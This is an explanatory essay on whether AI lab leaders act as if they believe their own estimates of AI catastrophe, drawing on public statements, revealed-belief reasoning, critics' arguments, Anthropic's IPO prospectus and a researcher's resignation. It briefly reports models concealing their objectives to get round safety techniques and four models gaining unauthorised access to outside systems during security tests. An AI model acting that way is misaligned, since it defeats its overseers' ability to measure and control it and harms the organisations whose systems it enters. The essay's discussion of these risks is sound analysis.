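# Do AI Developers and Governments Act as if They Believe Their Own Estimates of AI Catastrophe?

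## What AI leaders have said, and how an action can show a belief

For more than a decade, people who build artificial intelligence have warned in public that it might kill everyone or do damage on a similar scale. Several have given a probability, often 10% or more. Many of the same people run or work for the companies behind frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, and those companies keep building more powerful systems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Passengers would get off, and they would wonder why Boeing was still building the aircraft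 and whether the head of safety meant what he said.

People in the field call such a number a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The feared disaster could happen in two broad ways. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, or they could lose control of an AI system that pursues goals of its own. Many who worry about losing control expect it to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little human input.

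### The statements

The campaign group ControlAI keeps a dated list of quotations from the heads of the labs and well-known researchers, *AI Industry Leaders*. Journalists obtained some of the most-cited estimates directly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave his on stage, as Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), posted his estimate after a colleague resigned with a public warning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes the text of his post. The 2023 joint declaration is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

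| Speaker | Date | Number | Event meant | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None given | ControlAI |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilate humanity (the questioner's phrase) | 5 to 10 years | ControlAI |
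| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | June 2024 | Over 50% | "The existential threat" | None given | ControlAI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported September 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | None given | Axios |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | June 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | ControlAI |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Axios |
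| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | None | Superintelligence as the greatest threat to mankind's existence | None given | ControlAI |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | February 2025 | None | None named; he calls the view that there is nothing to worry about "insane" | None given | ControlAI |
| Joint statement | May 2023 | None | Human extinction | None given | Center for AI Safety |

Amodei's estimate has changed, and so has what it measures. In July 2023 he guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong (Fortune, 2023). By October the range was 10–25%. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would be fatal, quotes the rest of that answer, in which Amodei said there was therefore a 75 to 90 percent chance that the technology arrives and "everything goes fine". In 2025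 an interviewer asked for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25% chance of things going really, really badly and a 75% chance of things going really, really well. It is unclear how much of the 25% is extinction. The two figures add up to 100%, leaving no room for a middling future, which suggests a rough guess more than a worked-out forecast. In January 2026 he wrote in a long essay on AI's dangers, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*).

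Musk has given roughly the same probability for different bad outcomes. In October 2024 he told an investment conference in Riyadh that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI "goes bad". The following March, answering Senator Ted Cruz, he gave the same range for the annihilation of humanity by killer robots. The columnist Damian Reilly reports both remarks in *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*, along with Musk's comment that the glass was 80 to 90 per cent full, since the likely alternative was extreme prosperity for all. In July 2026 an interviewer from The Economist asked whether the 10 to 20 per cent still held, and Musk did not deny the danger, according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two months later he put the good outcome at about 90 per cent and the bad one at 10 per cent, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026),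 a Russian report of an interview with China Media Group. Ten per cent was already the bottom of his range, so it is unclear whether he changed his mind.

Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given one estimate based on his own judgment and a lower one that takes other people's views into account. In June 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he did not say so because other people think it is lower. This fits a table on the Sizzltek Wiki, which labels the higher figure his independent impression and 10–20% his view all things considered. He has also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Hinton left Google in 2023 and no longer builds these systems, so there is little conduct to compare with his estimates. They matter here mainly as evidence that the builders' figures are not eccentric.

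People who repeat Legg's answer tend to leave out some of its conditions. The interviewer had asked about the consequences of "badly done AI", and Legg's answer covered the period within a year of something like human-level AI. He added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate, in a passage that appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, another page by the publishers of the Yudkowsky and Soares material. Hubinger's statement is the plainest of the set because he named both the event and the period. The Gulf Daily News reported that he also called the risk from existing models low; he worries that the technology will soon improve itself.

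Altman, Hassabis and the joint statement describe a danger without giving a probability. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He said in January 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and in October 2025 he answered "Yes" when asked whether he still held the 2015 view. The greatest threat can still be unlikely if the other threats are smaller. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", also without giving a figure.

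Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg, Hinton, two co-founders of xAI and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the one-sentence 2023 statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is the clearest common position the labs' leaders have taken on extinction. But signing commits a person only to a priority, so someone who thinks the chance is 1% could sign as readily as someone who thinks it is 60%.

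### Why the numbers do not line up

A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on which outcome counts as doom. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on training AI with human feedback, put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future in the same period at 46%. A reader could honestly report either figure as his p(doom).

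The estimates also cover different periods. Musk's 20% covers five to ten years from 2025 and Hubinger's covers a decade from 2026, but Amodei's could cover a century. A 25% risk over ten years calls for very different conduct this year than the same risk over a hundred years.

Estimates also depend on what the speaker assumes. Legg's figure applies only once human-level AI exists, and in January 2025 he still put the chance of that within three years at 50%. Multiplying the two gives a 2.5% to 25% chance of extinction by about the end of the decade, or less if some of the AI is not badly done. This is only an illustration, because the two answers are more than thirteen years apart. But a headline that sets "5 to 50%" beside Hubinger's "over 10%" compares a conditional probability with an unconditional one.

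Yudkowsky and Soares object to a single p(doom) for a related reason. One person may give a high number because they think nobody can prevent the catastrophe, another because they think people could prevent it and won't. Pichai, by contrast, is optimistic about the outcome because he expects humanity to pull together if the danger proves high. His p(doom) is therefore partly a forecast of how people will behave, including his own company. This makes it harder to judge a speaker's conduct against their p(doom), because the number may already assume that the conduct will change.

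Experts' estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) opens with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, a founder of modern AI, at effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered into two outlooks, one of AI as a controllable tool and one of AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety research. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the survey is better evidence of how these beliefs relate to each other than of how common each one is. In a larger 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two leading AI conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so the lab leaders' estimates are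 not unusual by comparison.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that all such figures are guesses and that governments should not act on them. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, as a car insurer does, or by reasoning from a trusted theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts. Neither is available for extinction by AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and the median among specialist forecasters was 0.38%. A good track record cannot settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never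 goes below 1%, even for events far rarer than that. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that she is worse than a flawless rival. They suspect the estimates are too high, since people who think AI will transform the world are the ones who become AI researchers. They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

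Most of this criticism of the numbers as forecasts seems right, and Hinton and Legg have said nearly as much about their own. The policy advice is more open to question, because if the true figure behind a 10% estimate could be 0.1%, it could also be 40%. For judging developers' conduct, though, the quality of the forecast matters less than whether the speaker believes it. Someone who sincerely thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster has the same reason to be careful whether or not they have good evidence for it. But people are likely to hold a number less firmly when it is a guess. Inside a lab, as the Axios reporters put it, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, and a number used that way may not guide many decisions.

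### From an action to a belief

A revealed-belief argument infers what someone believes from what they do rather than what they say. Suppose a homeowner pays $600 for a year of fire insurance that would cover the full loss of her $300,000 house. If she buys insurance only when she expects to at least break even, she must think the chance of losing the house to fire that year is at least 1 in 500 ($600 divided by $300,000).

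She probably doesn't think that. Losing the house might hurt her far more than $300,000 suggests, or her bank might require the policy. Her neighbour, who has no insurance, might think fires are very rare, expect the insurer to find a reason not to pay, or not have $600. Someone who knew only that she bought the policy and her neighbour didn't could say very little about what either of them believes about fire.

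The general rule is that a precaution is worth taking if

probability × loss × share of the risk it removes > cost

or, in letters, p × L × r > C. For insurance, r is the share of the loss that the policy makes good. The rule is ordinary expected-value reasoning, which Narayanan and Kapoor also describe: an outcome with a 10% chance of happening counts for a tenth of what it would count for if it were certain. Rearranging gives the implied probability, C ÷ (L × r), the number at which the precaution just breaks even. Someone who takes the precaution acts as if p is above it, and someone who declines acts as if p is below it. But the observer sees only the choice. To get p out of it, he has to bring his own values for the other three terms, and the answer is only as good as those.

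A house has a market price and a life does not, so economists use the value of a statistical life: the sum that people or agencies will pay for small reductions in risk which together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they pay $10 million between them and expect one death fewer. In US policy the figure is about $10 million or more. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies it to AI in one line:

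1% risk of death × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year of American economic output per person, for a risk a tenth the size of those in many of the statements. The same calculation at 10% gives $1 million, which most people could not pay. The method is less reliable for risks this large, because the $10 million figure comes from how people treat tiny risks, and nobody knows whether it scales up proportionally. Jones's case for spending depends on how well the spending works, which is the term r again.

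The effect of that term is easiest to see in a single decision. Suppose an engineer at an AI company would lose $500,000 by resigning, and she stays. If she counts only her own life, at $10 million, and her resignation would somehow remove the whole danger, then staying implies that she thinks the probability of catastrophe is at most $500,000 ÷ $10 million, or 5%. If she has been telling people 10%, her conduct is inconsistent with that estimate.

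If, more realistically, her leaving would remove a thousandth of the danger, the threshold rises to 5,000%, which no probability can exceed. Even if she were certain that AI would kill her, this narrow calculation would give her no reason to resign. But if she counts all 8 billion people alive at the same $10 million each, and her leaving would remove only a millionth of the danger, the threshold drops to about 1 in 160,000. Staying then looks inconsistent with every estimate in the public statements.

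The engineer, her salary and her decision are the same in each case, but the cases differ in whose lives she counts and what she thinks her leaving would change. That change is her counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if she leaves and what happens if she stays. She might even think it is negative, if she expects a less careful person to take her place. So an action shows a combination of someone's beliefs and values, never just the probability they assign to catastrophe.

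Observers have explained the developers' conduct in four main ways, which differ over which part of the inequality accounts for it. On the disbelief reading, the builders' real p is far below the one they state, and their warnings serve some other purpose or repeat what people around them say. On the recklessness reading, the builders mean the number and the inequality favours stopping, but they carry on regardless. On the race reading, r explains their conduct, because a single developer's leaving the race would have no effect if rivals would build the same systems anyway. On the fourth reading, the benefits are worth the risk, and C is the large term because a developer who stops gives up the medicines, wealth and longer lives that AI might bring. Two or more of these readings can be true of the same company, and quite possibly of the same person.

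## The view that the builders do not believe their own warnings

On the disbelief reading, the people who run the AI companies do not really think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, whatever they say in interviews. The argument for this is short, and its strongest version starts from the people they care about most:

1. Nobody who really expected a one-in-ten chance that their work would kill their own children would carry on with it, if they could stop.
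2. The people who run the leading AI companies could stop. No one forces them to do this work, and most of them could live comfortably without it.
3. They carry on.
4. So they do not really expect a one-in-ten chance that their work will kill their children.

Nobody disputes that the builders carry on, and few would dispute that they could stop, so the argument depends on its claim about what a sincere person would do. It includes the builders' children to answer the easy reply that people knowingly take such risks. Plenty of people gamble with their own lives, and many feel little about strangers, but very few parents would take the same gamble with their children.

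### Who makes the argument

David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, expressed a version of this view in June 2026. Anthropic had just proposed that AI labs, including itself, prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. In a reply quoted by Outlook Business, Sacks listed the company's warnings about nuclear-scale danger, lost jobs and the end of humanity, and added "then race ahead anyway". He summed up the proposal as "you want the government to save us from... you". In August he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety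 regulation.

By October, Sacks had described Amodei's published call for the industry to control its pace as an alibi, according to a Chinese blogger's translation of his remarks, 历史的进城 (2026), *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明*. He argued that if recursive self-improvement went badly wrong, Anthropic could say it had asked everyone to slow down and been refused. He thought the company knew in advance that the world would never agree, which made the call virtue signalling.

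This is a charge of hypocrisy, and a company can be hypocritical and still believe its own warnings. Someone who prepares an alibi for a disaster presumably thinks the disaster could happen. Taken literally, Sacks's October remarks fit a company that sees the danger and goes ahead anyway better than one that made it up.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and professor at New York University, also objected to the June proposal. He said that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take, ahead of its share offering, and he called the proposal "the most incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric". But a company can believe a danger is real even if it doesn't intend to adopt the remedy it proposes. The "cost-free" charge has also become harder to defend, because in late November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according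 to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

The version closest to the numbered argument is older and comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he pointed out that people who warn about AI while building or funding it don't act in line with their words, and told readers to go by the actions. He suggested that confessing to dangerous work is a way to claim that the work is important without sounding boastful. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, became one of the most vocal promoters of a related idea, that AI executives spread fear to capture their regulators. Both men had a stake in the matter, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and Meta stood to lose from strict rules on the models it gave away, but this doesn't make them wrong, just as Amodei's stake doesn't make him wrong.

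### What the companies might gain

If the warnings are insincere, the companies must benefit from them. Critics allege several benefits, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

One suggested motive for the warnings is money. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", on the idea that a product powerful enough to end the world must be worth buying. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls "existential risk" the name of Anthropic's marketing department.

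The heads of the largest technology companies mostly play down the risk of extinction, which we would not expect if talk of extinction helped sell AI. Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in late 2024, collects their statements. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, so companies don't need to frighten investors to get rich from AI. Zuckerberg, who didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world, invited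 Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings.

Lovely's list is strong evidence against an industry-wide scheme, but weaker evidence against a suspicion about one company. Microsoft and Amazon have large businesses besides AI, while Anthropic and OpenAI had little else to sell and needed billions from outside investors. A reputation for taking the danger seriously might be worth much more to them. Lovely did find that both companies' chiefs sounded more optimistic as the companies grew. Altman said in November 2023, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on AI's benefits in October 2024. Neither change lasted. Amodei gave his 25% estimate in September 2025, when Anthropic needed a story to attract investors less than ever, and Altman reaffirmed his 2015 warning the next month.

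Critics also say that the companies want rules that shut out rivals, which economists call regulatory capture. A licensing scheme with a negligible cost for a trillion-dollar company might put a start-up out of business. Trent writes that Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development "functions like a moat".

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from their largest models. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leading companies and spared nearly all start-ups. Google, OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, while Anthropic gave the amended bill lukewarm support. The governor vetoed it. Companies trying to frighten lawmakers into passing such a law would be unlikely to oppose it.

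They also seem to say less about extinction to lawmakers. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Altman's 2015 warning with his 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as possible concerns but left out the threat to humanity's existence. Samin, who wants much stricter rules, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. He says that its lobbyists barely differ from OpenAI's on existential risk when they talk to officials, and that they have worked against regulation. His account is second-hand and hostile, but it is hard to reconcile with capture, because a company that wanted to scare governments would presumably do so in person. Capture could still take a subtler form, in which a company opposes a strict law now and hopes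 to write a comfortable one later, and Anthropic did ask Congress for rules in November 2026.

Samin suspects a different motive, recruitment. He thinks Anthropic makes public statements that attract talented people who worry about AI, much as OpenAI once used its nonprofit structure to attract hires. This is probably the most plausible commercial use of the warnings, but it requires many people inside the company to believe them.

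In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decision-making, alleges that the warnings draw attention away from harms that are already happening. He starts with cigarette companies, whose executives met in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence about smoking by calling for more research. He writes that other industries copied them, and that even nuclear companies, which know about catastrophic risk, always played it down. He argues that AI executives instead talk up a future catastrophe, so that discrimination, disinformation and deepfakes look small by comparison and only the companies that build AI seem able to control it.

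Some of his evidence is about timing. Before 2023, he says, official papers on AI risk, such as a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021, never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning that the lab heads had signed that May, and moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He also says that Musk and some other executives signed the March 2023 open letter for a moratorium on new models, but none of them stopped developing such models.

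The moratorium letter supports the charge against Musk, who launched xAI the same year, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed it. The rest of the evidence shows that the warnings were useful to people who wanted a lighter AI Act, but not that anyone issued them for that purpose. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is unlikely, and executives more probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. The tobacco comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If companies with dangerous products nearly always deny the danger, an executive who volunteers that his product might kill everyone is not acting like a cynic, and may be sincere.

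### Signs that they mean it

The fears are older than the companies. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, traces them to the mid-2000s and notes that Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the subject by 2008. Legg gave his estimate in 2011. Altman's 2015 warning came nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding. Obsolete recounts that in June 2015 he joked in public that AI would probably destroy the world but would produce some great companies first. Yudkowsky and Soares say they talked to Altman and Musk before the pair co-founded OpenAI, and to Amodei before he joined it, and advised all three against their plans. These men came across the idea before they had a product to promote with it, whatever they believe today.

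People say much the same in private. About a year before he published his list, Lovely asked an employee of one of the companies whether its founders took the risk seriously. The employee, who had discussed it with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings", said it was usually "quite a genuine concern". The journalist Kevin Roose, whom Willison quotes, spent time at Anthropic in 2023 and found that "dread was a dominant theme". Anthropic has also reportedly sometimes asked job candidates whether they could accept its stock falling to zero, which *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy* (Marcus, 2026) contrasts with the company's enormous financial ambitions. This is weak evidence, since any start-up might ask the same question.

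Staff who leave are better witnesses, because they no longer have to please their employer. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, still described the safety work there as sincere. People with no link to the industry have given similar numbers. In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices corporate deception, put the chance that AI kills everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent".

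AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it is "demonstrably false" that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt (openparliament.ca). He said that he was working in the field long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and that the concerns go back decades. He thinks the chief executives are desperate because they believe they are a few years from building something that frightens them and want somebody to stop the race. He granted that they may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and that some want "to make tons of money".

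Krueger's evidence disproves the claim that companies invented the fear, but it can't show that any particular executive still feels it. People can keep repeating an old belief out of habit after it has faded, and the employee who vouched for the founders may have been too close to them to judge their sincerity.

### Would a sincere person stop?

The builders' decision to carry on is weaker evidence of insincerity if many sincere people would do the same. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a lab head believes his own 10% estimate of catastrophe and that he doesn't. An insincere head would certainly carry on. If only 1 in 20 sincere heads would, then seeing him carry on cuts the chance that he believes his estimate from 50% to about 5% (0.05 ÷ 1.05). If 4 in 5 sincere heads would, the chance falls only to about 44% (0.8 ÷ 1.8).

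The argument about children is persuasive because the true number seems nearer to 1 in 20, and for parents in general that may well be right. But lab heads are not a random sample of parents. Worried people who would refuse to build such systems have mostly left the field or never entered it, so those still in charge have found some reason to continue. Many of them think that their own children would be no safer if they stopped, because a rival would build the same thing. Others expect AI to cure diseases that their children might otherwise die of. A few may not mind the prospect of extinction. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". Even if these reasons are bad, a lab head who actually holds one of them could continue while believing the risk is high, so his continuing is weak evidence of how likely he thinks catastrophe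 is.

### The prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue if it contains a false statement or leaves out something important. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. The State of AI argues that for five years existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that listing risks under legal liability is different. Nobody can sue a chief executive for giving an insincere p(doom) on a podcast.

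The list takes up 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares this with 15,600 words in Meta's. The article's chart also includes Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, at 50,400, so some of the length is probably due to how lawyers treat any unfamiliar technology.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's main sentence on extinction in full. In it, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and others in the industry, that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that the company mentions existential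 risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as prosaic, and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

He is right about the sentence, and its wording affects what liability can prove. The sentence is true as long as someone has raised such concerns, and people have, so Amodei could sign it whether his own estimate was 25% or zero. Shareholders also sue over dangers that a company hid, and hardly ever over a danger it mentioned that never arrived. After Amodei had spent years giving odds of disaster in interviews, leaving the subject out would have been reckless, so the sentence would probably be there whatever the management believes.

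Anthropic's statements in its own voice are better evidence. It tells investors that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure how well they are aligned. Four of the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, though Anthropic says it found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. A court could check these claims. They show that the company takes loss of control seriously as an engineering problem. That falls short of believing there is a 10% chance of extinction, but it is even less consistent with inventing the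 risk for marketing.

Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that after a catastrophic AI incident no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, "may have sufficient capacity" to cover the harm. This must refer to disasters short of extinction, since extinction would leave no one to make claims. The company adds that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. He complains that the company considers harms only as risks to its shareholders and says little about how its products could harm everyone else, though the purpose of a prospectus is to inform investors. The line about litigation is a problem for the theory that the warnings are marketing, because it means that by 2026 the company's lawyers regarded them as a liability.

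### What a share price can reveal

Investors seemed unmoved by the warnings. *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO* (Marcus, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic set a price range that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion. This may not mean that investors who have read the warnings disbelieve them, because the end of the world is hard to price. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) satirises this difficulty with a list of risk factors in which imaginary lawyers invite investors to calculate the shares' terminal value and then regret the word "terminal".

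Investors collect returns only if humanity survives, so a risk of extinction lowers the expected value of every investment by the same proportion. Suppose that $100 of Anthropic shares would grow to $300 over ten years if humanity survives, and $100 of government bonds would grow to $150. A 10% risk of extinction reduces the expected values to $270 and $135, but the shares are still worth twice as much as the bonds. The same would be true at 50%. Believing that the world has a 10% chance of ending therefore gives a buyer no reason to prefer bonds.

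Share prices might even rise with the danger, since an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to earn a great deal if it didn't kill them. Fear of extinction would show up more in how much people save. Someone who doubts that there will be a 2040 has less reason to save for it, and if enough people had such doubts, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023.

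Smaller disasters are different, because an accident that killed thousands could bring ruinous lawsuits or a government takeover while bonds kept paying. A high share price therefore does suggest that investors don't expect many such accidents, or don't expect the company to pay for them. But the price reflects what investors believe, and the disbelief argument is about the builders. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped the day it delayed its model, though it is unclear what to make of this. A critic could say that caution is good for business, but a company can't be sure beforehand that a delay will raise its share price, and share prices rise for many reasons.

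### If they were sincere, wouldn't they do something drastic?

People often make the same kind of argument about those who warn about AI without building it. Goedecke reports that when Coxon resigned, some readers thought he couldn't be serious, because anyone who really believed such things would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. By that reasoning, almost nobody can believe the warnings, because almost nobody bombs data centres.

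One reply is that violence is wrong, and people who believe this don't abandon the principle when the stakes rise. Most people who consider factory farming an atrocity have never attacked a farm, and nobody concludes that they secretly approve of it. Yudkowsky, who thinks that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, has argued for an international treaty that states would enforce by destroying illegal data centres if necessary, but he rejects violence by private individuals. He has also spent more than twenty years on the subject, so an argument that implies he is insincere is flawed.

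Violence also wouldn't lower the risk. Goedecke points out that nobody can bomb every data centre in the world. An attack on one would delay one company for a while, and its rivals would carry on. It would also discredit everyone who wants AI slowed by law, which most of them think is the only remedy that could work. In the inequality, r is about zero or negative, so even someone certain of doom would have no reason to attack.

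Lawful but drastic steps are a fairer test of belief, and some people do take them. Coxon gave up his job, and in September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. Most worried people do much less, as people usually do about their worries. Goedecke mostly finds the danger too silly to believe, but he still thinks that people who have spent two decades explaining what they believe deserve to be treated as sincere.

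### What is left of the view

The claim that AI companies made up the danger to sell their products is false. A weaker criticism is defensible, but it concerns how firmly AI leaders hold their estimates more than whether they are lying. Amodei has put the risk at 25% on stage, while his company's prospectus says that concerns have been raised. Musk has given the same 10 to 20% estimate for different disasters. People who had organised their lives around these estimates would probably state them more carefully.

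The suspicion about motives is also partly justified. Being known for worrying about AI has helped Anthropic recruit staff and stand out from its rivals, and people readily believe things that make their own work sound important. Someone can sincerely hold a commercially useful belief for years without noticing any conflict. Some people may also not believe their own warnings, most obviously the executives who signed a call for a moratorium in 2023 and kept building. But those whose warnings predate their companies and match what their staff say in private more likely believe the danger is real without being firmly committed to an exact figure. This does not explain why they carry on.

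## The view that they believe the warnings and act against them

On this view, AI developers are reckless because they believe their own estimates of catastrophe and keep building when by any ordinary standard they should stop. Their sincerity makes the accusation worse, since an executive who invents a danger to sell shares is dishonest, but one who believes in the danger and helps create it is risking other people's lives. Much of the best evidence for this view comes from one week in September 2026, when Anthropic employees said publicly that they believed the warnings and that the company did not yet know how to prevent the disaster.

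### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

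Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", in a passage quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Anthropic's staff do understand the stakes, he wrote, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. He did not call the safety work at either company fake. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Anthropic's employees receive their shares only after six months, so Coxon, who left after four, received none. He still holds shares in OpenAI.

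Colleagues who were staying agreed with him. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in his reply. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible rivals. He wrote that current methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them. The plan, insofar as he thought there was one, is for AI systems to become good enough at this work to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He added that he does safety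 research in the hope of making extinction less likely.

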